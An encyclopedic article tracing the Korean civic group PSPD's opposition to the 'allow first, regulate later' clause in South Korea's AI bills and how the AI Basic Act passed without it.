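# PSPD's opposition to the "allow first, regulate later" clause in South Korea's AI Basic Act

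## The clause and the organisation that opposed it

"Allow first, regulate later" (우선허용·사후규제) was the heading of a draft article in several South Korean AI bills. This allow-first clause would have let companies develop AI and put it on the market by default, with the authorities regulating afterwards where problems appeared. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD, 참여연대), a civic watchdog in Seoul, opposed the clause, mostly in joint papers with three allied groups. Legislators dropped it from the bill they were working on in 2023, but members of parliament included it again in two bills in 2024. The National Assembly then passed the AI Basic Act, the country's general law on AI, without the clause.

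PSPD began on 10 September 1994 with around 200 members and had about 13,000 by July 2012. It works from outside the Assembly by issuing public statements, sending lawmakers written opinions on pending bills, and joining coalitions when a subject needs more expertise or people than it has. Its Public Interest Law Center (공익법센터) handles AI law. Its usual partners on AI are the digital information committee of Minbyun (an association of progressive lawyers), the Institute for Digital Rights, and the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet, which later became the Digital Justice Network. A paper signed by all four groups represents PSPD's position, but an article by the head of Jinbonet does not, even where the two organisations agree.

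### How a bill becomes law

A Korean bill goes first to the standing committee for its subject. AI bills go to the science committee, which covers the work of the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry). That ministry promotes the AI industry and now also administers the AI Basic Act. A subcommittee reads the bill in detail, and rival bills on the same subject are often merged at this stage, as the AI bills were in November 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The full committee then votes.

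A bill then goes to the judiciary committee, which checks other committees' bills for legal form and consistency before they reach the plenary. These last steps can follow one another quickly. The Assembly timetable in Shin & Kim's *Policy and Law Report Vol.174* (2023), a newsletter from a large Seoul law firm, scheduled a judiciary subcommittee to review other committees' bills on Wednesday 22 February 2023, the full judiciary committee to review them on Thursday, and the plenary to meet on Friday.

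South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in a plenary session on 26 December 2024. Once a bill passes the plenary, it goes to the government, and the president has 15 days to veto it (Shin & Kim, *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과*, 2024). According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the Act was promulgated on 21 January 2025 and took effect on 22 January 2026, together with its enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the details.

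Bills that the National Assembly has not passed by the end of its term lapse, and supporters must reintroduce them in the next Assembly. The dispute over the clause therefore has two rounds, one in the 21st Assembly, which sat until May 2024, and one in the 22nd.

### Where the idea came from

Korean officials and lawyers had discussed the principle for years before the AI bills as "negative" regulation, in which the law lists what is forbidden and permits everything else. *한국형 규제샌드박스 제도 도입경위 및 동향*, a history of the reforms by the lawyer 박, connects the discussion to the spread of broadband after 2000, when companies began to offer services that combined several technologies and did not fit any existing permit.

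Parliament first responded with the ICT convergence act, in force since February 2014. Under Article 3(7), national and local government were to allow new converged technologies and services in principle, so long as they broke no existing law. The act also created a temporary permit for products without a suitable licence, but only where no ministry had jurisdiction over them, and almost every product fell under some ministry. 박 reports that officials issued four such permits from 2015 to 2017, including one for a Bluetooth scale.

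President Moon Jae-in's government went further in September 2017, when a meeting chaired by the prime minister adopted "allow first, regulate later" as the rule for new industries and technologies. In March 2018, members of the ruling party introduced five bills to carry it out. The Citizens' Coalition for Economic Justice (경실련) published the drafts with commentary in *문재인정부의 규제완화, 무엇이 문제인가?* (2018), a collection of forum papers.

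The draft for the ICT convergence act deleted Article 3(7), which had favoured new products within the limits of existing law. Its replacement, Article 3-2, allowed anyone to do business with new converged technologies and services, and government was to restrict them only in cases such as harm to people's lives, safety or the environment. Government also had to try to bring its other laws and systems into line with this principle.

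Parliament passed the amendments to the ICT convergence act in September 2018, along with similar amendments to the laws on industrial convergence and on special regional zones. According to 박, all three laws contain the allow-first principle.

The Framework Act on Administrative Regulations is more general because it governs how public bodies make rules. Under the 2018 draft, a public body writing rules for products based on new technology had to give priority to certain methods. One was to list every restriction and permit everything else. Another was to impose no duties before a product's release and add them later if necessary. The Assembly passed this amendment on 28 March 2019. 박 calls its provisions declaratory because they state the principle and require the government to tidy up its regulations, but do not license any particular product.

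On 22 August 2018, PSPD co-hosted an emergency forum on the five bills in the National Assembly with the Citizens' Coalition, the small left-wing Justice Party and two of that party's legislators. A lawyer from PSPD's welfare and tax team spoke at the forum. In the main paper, the Justice Party's policy chief, Kim Yong-shin, argued that deleting the condition in Article 3(7) meant giving up prior regulation for life, safety and the environment. PSPD had therefore taken part in organised criticism of the principle more than four years before the science committee's AI bill.

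Despite their general principle, the 2018 laws still required official review before a product blocked by an existing rule could reach the market. The company had to apply to a ministry for relief under what Koreans call the regulatory sandbox. It could get a temporary permit to sell, for which it had to submit evidence of safety, or an exemption for a limited trial under official supervision. Either generally lasted two years and could be extended once. The company also had to carry liability insurance or arrange another way to compensate people it harmed.

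The principle entered AI policy with the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which the government's ministries issued jointly on 17 December 2019. Oh Byoung-il, Jinbonet's president, describes the strategy in an article for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an international network to which Jinbonet belongs. He writes that the strategy treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity, adopted "allow first, regulate later" as its approach to regulation, and left companies to regulate themselves with the help of an ethics code.

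Policy then moved along those lines. The science ministry produced ethics standards with ten requirements in December 2020 and a voluntary checklist and development guide in February 2022. The government also published a roadmap for AI laws and regulation in December 2020, according to the law firm Hwawoo's *AI 컴플라이언스와 거버넌스* (2024). By contrast, Oh writes, 120 civil society organisations called in May 2021 for an AI act with a national supervisory system, risk assessment, transparency and a means of redress.

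### What the clause would have done

The 2023 bill, which provoked the dispute, merged several members' proposals and was prepared in consultation with the science ministry. One of those proposals was bill 18726, tabled on 7 December 2022 under almost the same title as the merged text. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a survey of pending AI bills, summarises it as a law that would promote the AI industry and write the allow-first principle into statute. AI research and development and the launch of AI services would be allowed first and regulated only if a problem arose. For AI in high-risk areas, the bill would require advance notice and measures to secure trustworthiness. Digital Policy Alert's *Act Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trustworthy AI*, an entry in a database of digital legislation, similarly describes the merged bill as requiring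 no prior government approval for developers.

Under the default, a company could develop and sell software that scores job applicants from video interviews without asking anyone for permission or showing an official that the scores were accurate or fair. If the software counted as high-risk, the company would have to give the extra notice and take the trustworthiness measures, but it would still be free to sell the software without permission. Neither Shin & Kim nor Digital Policy Alert mentions any official approval required before a high-risk system is released.

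Anyone who wanted the software restricted, including an authority, would therefore have to show that it was dangerous. If nobody knew whether the scores were biased, the product would stay on sale, whereas a licensing system would keep it off the market until someone found out. This is the clause's main practical effect, and it matters most for products whose faults are hard to see from outside.

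The clause itself would therefore give an authority very little to do before release, though other statutes would still apply. Oh notes in an article for APC that the laws on personal information and fair trade already covered AI systems. The case of Lee Luda, a chatbot launched in December 2020, shows how regulation after the event worked under those laws. The chatbot drew criticism for hate speech against women, disabled people and other groups, and the Personal Information Protection Commission penalised it for breaches of the personal information law. The public could see what Lee Luda was saying, whereas a job applicant rejected by an AI system sees only the rejection. Oh points out that no Korean law then required AI providers to check their data for bias or to keep records that would allow a fault to be traced to its source.

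The clause's likely effect is harder to judge than its heading or the later dispute suggests. A 2019 amendment to the Framework Act on Administrative Regulations already required public bodies writing rules for new technology to consider the after-release approach first. An allow-first article in an AI statute would have repeated that preference for AI specifically, and probably strengthened it, since a ministry or a company could cite the article against any proposal for checks before release. Removing the clause from an AI bill likewise leaves the same principle in place in the general statutes.

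### The rest of the bill and the vote of 14 February 2023

Besides the clause, the merged bill provided for a Basic Plan for AI and an AI Committee to guide AI's development in Korea. It also established ethical principles and set requirements for high-risk AI. According to Digital Policy Alert, the bill identified high-risk AI by criteria including safety and a direct connection to human beings.

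Oh's judgement of the bill is much harsher. He writes that it contained no obligations or penalties to make providers control the risks of AI, and no remedies for people whom AI harmed. If the other two accounts are right, he overstates the lack of obligations, since both describe duties for high-risk systems. But neither account mentions penalties or remedies, and a duty to make a system trustworthy is much weaker if providers face no penalty for breaking it.

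Accounts also differ on who voted for the bill on 14 February 2023. Digital Policy Alert reports that the science committee passed it, yet lists its status as "under deliberation". The vote was most likely the subcommittee's. If the full committee had approved the bill, it would have sent a single committee text to the judiciary committee, and later records suggest that it did not. The timetable in Shin & Kim's newsletter shows no science committee meeting in the week of 20 February. In late June, Shin & Kim still listed bill 18726 under its own number and did not mention a committee version. Oh, writing before the general election of April 2024, says only that the committee had "discussed" the merged bill, and describes it as still under debate in the Assembly.

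If so, the text was still some way from becoming law. The full committee could amend it or take no action on it, and PSPD and its allies had time to oppose the clause before any committee vote to advance it.

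## The 2023 bill: objections to the clause and its removal

Chang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea*, confirm that the vote on 14 February 2023 took place in the science committee's legislative review subcommittee. Their study is a campaigners' account, produced by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights, two of PSPD's usual partners. They object to the procedure as well as the bill. They write that there had been too little public discussion of AI's risks, even though the law was entirely new, and that the minutes show the subcommittee passed the text without much debate on the main questions.

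Civil society groups asked the full committee not to take up the bill and sent it a written opinion. The groups had written to the Assembly, but the science ministry replied on 26 April 2023, and the groups then submitted a rebuttal. Chang and colleagues consider the ministry to have been effectively in charge of the bill's content. They do not name the organisations behind the opinion or the rebuttal, so it is uncertain whether PSPD signed either. PSPD signed a joint statement on AI policy in May 2024, and in October 2024 it joined its three partners in opposing the clause by name.

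### What the campaigners wanted instead

The demands predated the bill. The 120 organisations that called for an AI act issued their declaration on 24 May 2021, a month after the privacy regulator penalised the company behind the Lee Luda chatbot. According to *A Tough Balancing Act* (Park, Cho and Lim, 2024), a journal article on Korean AI policy, they addressed it to the government and the National Assembly. The declaration asked for supervision, risk assessment, transparency, redress and public participation.

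An allow-first rule conflicts most directly with the demand for risk assessment, which is of little use to people if it comes after they have been harmed. The campaigners asked for more than the clause's deletion because a bill without it could still lack the supervision, assessment and redress on the 2021 list.

During 2023, digital-rights groups including Jinbonet wrote their own AI bill. They presented the draft to other activists and experts at an APC-funded forum on 22 November and planned to propose it to the Assembly. Oh describes this work in his APC article but does not mention PSPD's part in it.

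### The argument against the clause

Oh first pointed out that Korean companies and public bodies were already using AI for hiring, taxi dispatch and other purposes, and that some of these systems had caused harm or serious controversy. As he read it, the bill contained no duties, penalties or remedies, so the people subject to a system's decisions would suffer the consequences of its faults.

Oh overstates the lack of duties, but Park and colleagues, who were not part of the campaign, also found the requirements for high-risk AI thin. They describe a 2022 bill that was apparently merged into the 2023 text. It required operators of high-risk AI only to notify people, and left the government to build the infrastructure for trustworthy AI. A bill introduced in November 2021 had gone much further, setting specific legal obligations for developers and operators, with extra duties for high-risk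 AI and rights for its users. Assembly members therefore had a stricter Korean model available when they chose the lighter one.

The campaigners supported their argument with four main cases, which differ a good deal in what they show about regulating after release.

The best documented case is the chatbot Lee Luda. Its developer, ScatterLab, had trained it on private conversations collected through the company's other services without proper consent. The chatbot attracted hundreds of thousands of users in less than a month. ScatterLab suspended the service after the chatbot's remarks caused an outcry, and later scrapped the model. The privacy regulator opened an investigation in January 2021 and imposed fines and corrective measures in April. ScatterLab then adopted new ethics and privacy policies and added a system for detecting abuse. It launched a new version in October 2022, after tests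 in which the replies were on average 99.78% non-toxic.

Supporters of the clause could reasonably cite this as a success, since the authorities acted within about four months and the company later released a better product. But the regulator penalised ScatterLab for misusing personal data, while the hateful remarks ended because the public complained and the company withdrew the chatbot. If ScatterLab had obtained its data properly, the regulator would have had little basis to act against the same remarks.

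Hiring software is a different case because the campaigners had no proven harm to point to. Public institutions adopted these tools after corruption in their recruitment became a public issue, and remote working during the pandemic encouraged use of the tools. Oh reports that the institutions had not properly verified the tools' risks or performance and had no data on either. This is evidence of missing checks rather than of discrimination, but under the clause the lack of data would leave the tools in use. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)*, an interview with Chang, adds that many people use generative AI every day but know less about the unseen systems used in hiring, welfare and finance.

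In the airport case, the Ministry of Justice and the science ministry gave a private company travellers' facial recognition data, without their consent, to upgrade the immigration system. Oh puts the number at 170 million Koreans and foreigners. That is more than three times South Korea's population, so the figure may count records rather than people. The case mainly supports the demand for independent supervision, because the science ministry was leading the work on the AI law and was also one of the two ministries that had handed over the data. It has little to do with product launches, since the alleged violation took place while the system was still in development.

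Kakao runs the country's dominant messaging app and a taxi service. In February 2023, the month of the subcommittee's vote, the Fair Trade Commission fined it for manipulating its dispatch algorithm in favour of its own taxis. The commission had also fined Naver, the largest Korean search company, in 2020 for favouring its own products in shopping results. Existing law could therefore penalise a company whose algorithm harmed competitors, but by Oh's account Kakao had already used its dominance to take over the taxi market when it was fined, and a fine does not compensate rival drivers for the fares they lost.

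In their joint opinion of 31 October 2024, PSPD and its three partners also disputed the view that it was too early to prohibit any kind of AI. They wrote that if the state waits until companies have built a harmful system, those companies will resist a ban. Letting firms invest in products that the law may later forbid would also be bad for industry, they argued. The same reasoning applies to the clause, but it is strongest for the few uses that a government might want to ban outright, because for most products a later rule would require changes rather than withdrawal.

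### The case for regulating later

Most of what is known about the other side's arguments comes from its opponents. Oh writes that industry, sympathetic experts and conservative newspapers saw no need to hurry. In their view, the European Union was regulating AI because it had fallen behind, whereas South Korea had an industry to build. Naver and Kakao were developing large models, and public opinion strongly favoured domestic technology companies. In a 2025 article for APC, Oh also reports the argument that AI adoption was still at an early stage, so the country could first strengthen its companies against foreign competition and introduce rules gradually.

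The ministry took a similar view. In May 2024, PSPD and five other groups quoted its explanation for the absence of penalties: "excessive regulation may stifle the development of the industry." Park and colleagues trace this concern through several years of government policy. Officials worried about blocking a technology too early and accidentally picking winners, and preferred to encourage companies to regulate themselves.

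The argument about timing is less convincing for AI that is already making decisions about people. In the October 2024 opinion, the four groups replied that self-driving cars were on the roads and that AI was spreading quickly through workplaces and care homes. They cited the death of a worker in November 2023, crushed by an industrial robot that mistook the person for a box, and KB Kookmin Bank's dismissal of 240 call-centre staff at once in December 2023, after it introduced an AI advice service.

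The robot accident supports the groups' call for compulsory record-keeping, because investigators need records to determine why a machine failed. The dismissals are a weaker example, because a risk assessment or bias test would probably not have saved those jobs, and the groups' proposals for AI providers were not mainly about employment.

The argument about competitiveness is harder to settle. Park and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether regulation slows innovation by raising costs or helps it by giving people confidence in the product, and that the answer depends on the country. Neither Oh nor the four groups estimate what their proposals would cost Korean companies. The ministry, in its quoted remark, does not explain why a penalty for breaking a duty would be excessive if the duty itself was acceptable.

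Self-regulation had a mixed record by then. Kakao published the Korean industry's first formal policy on ethical algorithms in January 2018, but five years later it was fined over its taxi dispatch. ScatterLab adopted its new ethics principles only after the Lee Luda scandal and the penalty. But Park and colleagues credit the scandal with prompting companies large and small to review their practices, which suggests that voluntary measures work better when companies have seen a regulator act.

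Oh's list of the campaigners' demands includes risk assessment but no general system of official approval, so the two sides were not choosing between the clause and a licence for every AI product. Ko Hak-soo, the head of the privacy regulator, proposed something in between at a conference on 23 June 2023, which Shin & Kim summarise. He wanted regulation based on principles, with stricter rules for riskier AI, and expected companies to do their best to protect people's rights both before and after release. A company could meet such duties without waiting for permission to sell. In practice, the two sides therefore disagreed about whether the law should require companies to do this work before release, and what would happen if they did not.

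### The Human Rights Commission's recommendation

Like the campaigners, the National Human Rights Commission, a state body that advises on rights, wanted the allow-first principle removed from the bill. It recommended the removal to the Speaker of the National Assembly on 21 August 2023. It also asked for provisions to prevent and regulate discrimination and other human rights violations, including human rights impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect people's rights.

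The Commission had taken this approach for several years. In 2020 it told the Assembly to include human rights protections in an earlier bill to promote the AI industry, as Park Cheol-eung reported in the newspaper Asia Economy. In May 2022 it issued guidelines on AI and human rights and recommended that the science minister and several regulators revise their laws to match. Asia Economy's *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance* reported that the Commission was concerned, among other things, that people affected by AI had no guaranteed say in its introduction or use.

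The recommendation carries more weight than another campaign statement would because it came from a public institution with a legal mandate, but it was not wholly separate from the campaign. Oh writes that Jinbonet's activists took part in the research for the Commission's guidelines and impact assessment tool, and that civil society groups had urged the Commission to take an active role in regulating AI.

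The clause was later removed from the bill, so Chang and colleagues overstate the outcome when they complain that the Assembly completely ignored the Commission's opinion. Their complaint is fair about the request for new protections, because by their account the revised bill did not strengthen companies' responsibilities.

### Who removed the clause, and when

Chang and colleagues write that the science ministry removed the clause and presented the change as a response to civil society's opinions. They criticize the ministry for deleting only one article and leaving out the stronger duties for companies that civil society groups had asked for. They also report that ministry officials said in closed meetings with businesses that they had "minimally incorporated civil society's opposing views."

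In the October 2024 opinion, PSPD and the three other groups state that the clause was deleted in the 21st Assembly because civil society had objected to it, but they do not say who deleted it.

Neither account dates the clause's removal. The clause was presumably still in the bill in August 2023, when the Human Rights Commission asked for it to be removed. Oh still describes the bill as advocating the principle in his first APC article, which dates from between the EU's agreement on its AI Act in December 2023 and the Korean election of April 2024. If Oh was referring to the latest text, the ministry removed the clause in the last months of the Assembly's term, but if he was referring to the February 2023 version, the ministry could have removed it in the autumn of 2023.

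It is also unclear how the clause was removed. Chang and colleagues write elsewhere that the ministry had "promised" at the end of the 21st Assembly to leave the clause out, and they mention no committee vote on an amended text. The ministry may therefore have offered a revised draft that legislators never formally adopted.

No known ministry or Assembly record confirms the deletion or gives another reason for it. Civil society's opposition is still the most likely cause, because the ministry reportedly cited it. But the reports come from campaigners who had an interest in claiming credit, and the Commission's recommendation may have mattered as much as their papers. The ministry also had practical reasons to give way, since the allow-first principle would remain in other Korean statutes and dropping the most criticised article might have helped the rest of the bill pass before the Assembly's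 term ended.

Despite the concession, the campaigners wanted the Assembly to discard the whole bill and leave the next Assembly to start again. The ministry kept pressing for a vote, citing the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on 21 and 22 May 2024, as a reason to hurry.

On 20 May, PSPD and five other groups published a joint statement addressed to the South Korean and other governments. The other signatories were PSPD's three usual partners, a campaign for free healthcare, and Cultural Action's technology and media committee. The six groups complained that the government had not invited its civil society critics to the summit. They also said the ministry was contradicting itself by warning about deepfakes while defending a bill without penalties, and they asked the 22nd Assembly to pass a law that would actually control AI's risks. The statement does not mention the allow-first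 clause, perhaps because the ministry had already given it up. The bill lapsed when the 21st Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024.

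## 2024: the clause returns in two bills and the Act passes without it

Members of the 22nd National Assembly began introducing new AI bills soon after taking office at the end of May 2024. On 1 July PSPD and its three usual partners published an opinion on the direction the law should take. They focused on a bill by Chung Jeom-sig of the ruling People Power Party, which did not contain the allow-first clause. In their October opinion, they recalled wanting an independent body to enforce the law, supervise compliance and provide redress.

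Later that month, *South Korean civic groups to draft own AI bill* (Yoo, 2024) reported that an alliance of 14 civic groups planned to submit its own draft soon, citing Jinbonet's president, Oh Byung-il. PSPD's part in the plan is unclear. The four groups wrote to the Assembly again in October, commenting on the legislators' bills without mentioning a draft of their own.

By then the clause was known to be controversial outside the campaign too. Asia Economy's *Kwon Chil-seung, Democratic Party Lawmaker Who Proposed the 'AI Basic Act'*, an interview from that summer, reported that the previous Assembly had failed to agree on a bill amid controversy over allow-first and similar principles. Kwon compared AI to a kitchen knife, saying the law forbids stabbing people but does not stop anyone from making knives. Industry still wanted a light law. At the science committee's first public hearing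 on the new bills, on 24 September, the head of LG's AI research institute, Bae Kyung-hoon, suggested a minimal set of standards, according to The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* (2024).

### The October 2024 opinion

The four groups dated their second opinion 31 October, and MLex's *South Korea civil society groups demand AI law contain more safety* (2024) reported its submission to parliament the next day. The opinion covered the eleven AI bills then pending. The allow-first clause appeared in two of them, as Article 11 of a bill by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party and Article 14 of a bill by Kim Woo-young of the opposition Democratic Party.

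The groups opposed both articles in one sentence near the end of a 17-page paper, arguing only that the clause had been deleted earlier. They wrote far more about the duties, penalties and rights that most of the bills lacked.

Kim Woo-young's bill shows why the groups did not judge a bill by the allow-first clause alone. It contained the clause but was stricter in some other respects than most of the bills without it. It was the only one of the eleven to distinguish clearly between a "provider", who develops and supplies an AI product, and an "operator", who runs it for their own work or services, and the groups endorsed those definitions. It was also the only one to define general-purpose foundation models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses. It would have required companies responsible for high-risk foundation models to report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity.

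The definitions determine who owes a duty to whom. The groups gave the example of an AI system for diagnosing disease, which involves a developer, a hospital and a patient. Most of the bills left it unclear whether the hospital was a business with duties or a "user" whom the law protected. The patient might not count as a user. The groups wanted the law to cover affected persons, meaning people subject to an AI system's decisions whether or not they use it.

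The groups also wanted the statute to ban some uses of AI outright. They cited social credit scoring in China, the American company Clearview AI's database of faces collected from the internet, and real-time remote biometric identification and predictive policing in some other countries. Only Kwon's bill provided for bans. The groups objected that it set out broad exceptions itself but left the government to decide by decree what to prohibit.

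Most bills listed areas of high-risk AI such as energy, medical devices, hiring and loans. The groups asked legislators to consider many more, including emotion recognition, education, immigration, courts, elections, and military and intelligence work. They also objected to the term "high-risk area", since not every system used in a sensitive area is dangerous.

They proposed separate duties for developers and deployers (the businesses that put a system to use). Developers would have to keep technical documents and logs, check that their training data was suitable, secure their systems, make them accessible to disabled people and give deployers adequate information. Deployers would have to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, manage its input data, report accidents, and notify affected people or explain decisions to them. Deployers of high-risk AI would also have to assess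 its effect on human rights, as the Human Rights Commission had recommended.

None of the eleven bills penalised a company for breaching its duties on high-risk AI. The science ministry said penalties needed social consensus, and the groups asked whether the other provisions did not need it too. They conceded that the duties in the bills were too vague to punish anyone for breaking, and said the Assembly would have to write more precise duties and penalties together, even if that took longer.

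The groups wanted affected persons to be able to complain to the authority about harm, and they cited the rights in a bill by Hwang Hee as a partial model. The bill would have let users demand an explanation, object to or refuse a high-risk AI service, and request the relevant records. The groups also sought safety duties for general-purpose models above a certain level of risk, and a public summary of the training data so that people could find out whether a company had used their work or personal information.

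Under all the bills, the science ministry would be in charge. The groups rejected this because they thought the ministry favoured industry and lacked expertise in safety and human rights. They supported a new AI safety institute, but feared that the industry association and the private AI committees in several bills would become lobbies for business.

### From nineteen bills to one Act

The two main parties' policy chiefs agreed on 13 November to go ahead with an AI law, and the science committee's subcommittee approved a merged text on 21 November. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* reported that the text left out provisions banning certain uses of AI because industry was worried about excessive regulation. The text combined 19 bills, including both bills with the allow-first clause. Shin & Kim attribute five of the 19 to the ruling party, twelve to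 the opposition and two to members of both.

The full science committee approved the text unanimously on 26 November and the judiciary committee approved it on 17 December, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Between those votes, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared and withdrew martial law, and the Assembly impeached him. This hardly affected the AI bill. It passed the plenary on 26 December with "overwhelming bipartisan support", according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*.

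The Act has no allow-first article. The official list of articles from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) contains no such heading. The list omits Article 26, but Shin & Kim identify that article as the legal basis for an industry association. Headings alone cannot rule out a similar sentence elsewhere in the Act, but Shin & Kim's summary does not describe one.

The negotiators' reasons for leaving the clause out are not known. The four groups had objected to it three weeks before the subcommittee voted, so their opinion may have helped. But only two of the eleven bills they reviewed had the clause, and the science ministry had already given it up in the previous Assembly. The earlier opposition therefore probably mattered more than the one sentence in the groups' October opinion.

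### The Act against the demands

The table compares the Act as the Assembly passed it in December 2024 with the main demands in the October opinion.

| Demand | The Act as passed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No allow-first clause | No such article | Met |
| Bans on some uses | None | Refused |
| A wider high-risk list | Adds the assessment of school pupils, but few of the other proposed areas | Partly met |
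| Separate duties for developers and deployers | Separates developers from businesses that offer services using AI, with some different duties | Partly met |
| Compulsory impact assessment | Businesses need only make an effort | Refused |
| Penalties for breaking duties | Fines of up to 30 million won, mostly after a warning stage | Partly met |
| Rights for affected persons | A definition and a general principle of explanation, but no complaints procedure | Mostly refused |
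| Rules for general-purpose models | Safety duties for very large systems, but no disclosure of training data | Partly met |
| An independent supervisor | The science ministry | Refused |

The Korean Act's clearest difference from European law is that it bans no AI practices. The EU's AI Act has a prohibited category above its high-risk one, whereas the Korean Act applies most of its duties to "high-impact" AI and some transparency duties to generative AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025).

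Lee Hae-min, an opposition legislator who had proposed the term "high-impact", defended the omission in Asia Economy's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"*. "You cannot regulate imagination," Lee said, adding that the Act was a framework and that the Assembly could later pass laws for particular fields. The first point does not apply to the October opinion, whose examples were systems that companies or governments had already built. The second is stronger, since a later law could ban a use. But such uses would remain lawful until the Assembly acted, unless another law already prohibited them, and the groups had warned that companies would by then have investments to defend.

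Lee's term improved one definition. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a system is high-impact only if it may significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights and also operates in a listed area. This largely addresses the groups' complaint that working in a sensitive area does not in itself make a system dangerous. The list changed little from Chung's bill. For example, it still covers biometric analysis only in criminal investigations and arrests, although the government can add areas by decree.

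The Act went further on penalties than the bills the groups had criticised. Article 40 lets the science ministry investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* reported that Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party complained at the committee that the original text had not included this power. The maximum fine is small, however, at roughly US$20,000. According to Shin & Kim, a company can be fined for failing to tell users that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying an order. A company that neglects risk management for a high-impact system can therefore be fined for it only if it disobeys a ministry order.

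At the same committee meeting, the culture ministry's copyright director supported the demand for disclosure of training data, asking for a requirement to disclose a list of the data used for generative AI. The Democratic Party's Kim Hyun rejected the proposal, and the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, said the government had already settled the matter that morning.

The groups had wanted military and intelligence AI on the high-risk list, but Article 4(2) exempts AI for defence or national security from the Act altogether and leaves the details to a decree. Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party told the judiciary committee that the exemption could exclude almost anything. He asked whether it would cover the tracking of legislators' locations during the martial law crisis two weeks earlier. Yoo replied that defence could have its own law later.

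Oh called the exemption "toxic" in his 2025 article for APC, and Chang and colleagues listed it among the Act's main faults. Both sources come from PSPD's allies rather than PSPD itself. The EU's Act has a similar exemption, according to an analysis from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, but Kim objected more specifically that the Korean government would define the exemption's limits itself.

### A hiring tool under three sets of rules

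Suppose a software company sells an employer a tool that scores job applicants from video interviews. The tool gives low scores to people with a speech impairment, but neither the company nor the employer has noticed.

Under the allow-first clause in the 2023 bill, the company could sell the tool without permission and would face no penalty for failing to meet the extra duties on high-risk AI. The authorities would step in only after someone noticed the bias, which might never happen.

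Under the AI Basic Act, the company can still sell the tool without official approval, but it must check in advance whether the tool is high-impact. It can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. Employment assessments are on the list of high-impact uses, so the tool very probably qualifies. The company must then manage the tool's risks, prepare a way to explain its results, protect users, provide for human oversight and keep records of these measures. If it did this properly, it might well discover the bias.

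The applicant gains much less. The company must tell "users" that the tool runs on high-impact AI, but the Act defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service, according to Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese law journal. Here that is most naturally the employer. The applicant is an affected person, who according to NYCU should receive a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a decision. Oh therefore slightly overstates the gap when he writes that the Act has no provision for affected persons' rights, but he is right about remedies. Shin & Kim's list of fines includes none for refusing an applicant an explanation.

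The employer may have no duties under the Act at all. Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, considers this the Act's biggest problem. In *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview by Kim Seong-i, she says that the Act lets off the companies and hospitals that use AI directly, and she cites job applicants as an example of the people it should protect. This is an ally's reading, not a statement by PSPD, but it matches the hospital-and-patient problem that all four groups raised in October 2024.

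The Personal Information Protection Act might help the applicant more. As Chang and colleagues explain, Article 37-2 gives people a right to refuse a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, and to demand an explanation. If a recruiter looks at the scores before rejecting the applicant, the decision is arguably no longer fully automated, so the right may not apply.

Under the four groups' demands, the company could also sell the tool without a licence, but it would have to check its training data and make the tool accessible to disabled people, both directly relevant to this fault. The employer would have to assess the tool's effect on human rights, monitor it in use and tell applicants about it. An applicant who suspected bias could ask for an explanation, object to the result and complain to an independent authority, which could use the company's logs to trace the cause.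 Penalties would apply to breaches of the duties themselves. All this would cost the company and the employer more.

### Reactions to the passage

PSPD is not known to have issued its own statement on the December vote. Oh reports that civil society groups held a press conference outside the Assembly to criticise the Act, but does not say which groups took part. The October opinion is therefore the best guide to PSPD's view at the time, and the Act fell well short of the standards in that opinion.

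Jinbonet made the fullest criticism. Oh wrote that civil society wanted an AI law soon but not a hasty one, and that the review subcommittee had considered this one in only two meetings. He complained that no legislator had fought for people's safety and rights, and that only civil society had been critical. Kim Yong-min's questions about the defence exemption contradict both claims, although Kim's party still supported the bill.

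Industry was also dissatisfied with the Act. Asia Economy's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development* reported that, five days after the vote, the Korea Internet Corporations Association's research institute published a paper titled "Promotion Laws That Block Industry". Yang Seung-yeop of the Korea Labor Institute, who was not part of either campaign, concluded in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025) that the Act combined the European emphasis on fundamental rights with the American emphasis on industry, but leaned towards industry.

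## PSPD's position on the Act since 2025

Since the Act passed, all of PSPD's known statements on AI have been joint ones, with between four and 29 other organisations. The groups no longer had an allow-first clause to oppose, so they concentrated on who would enforce the Act and what it offered people harmed by AI.

### Demands before and after the 2025 election

On 30 April 2025, about a month before a presidential election, 30 civic groups held a press conference at PSPD's hall in Seoul and published their demands to the candidates as *21대 대통령선거 디지털·AI 시대 민주주의 정책 요구* (2025). The signatories included PSPD, Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, Jinbonet, the Korean Confederation of Trade Unions, the teachers' union and several consumer and environmental organisations.

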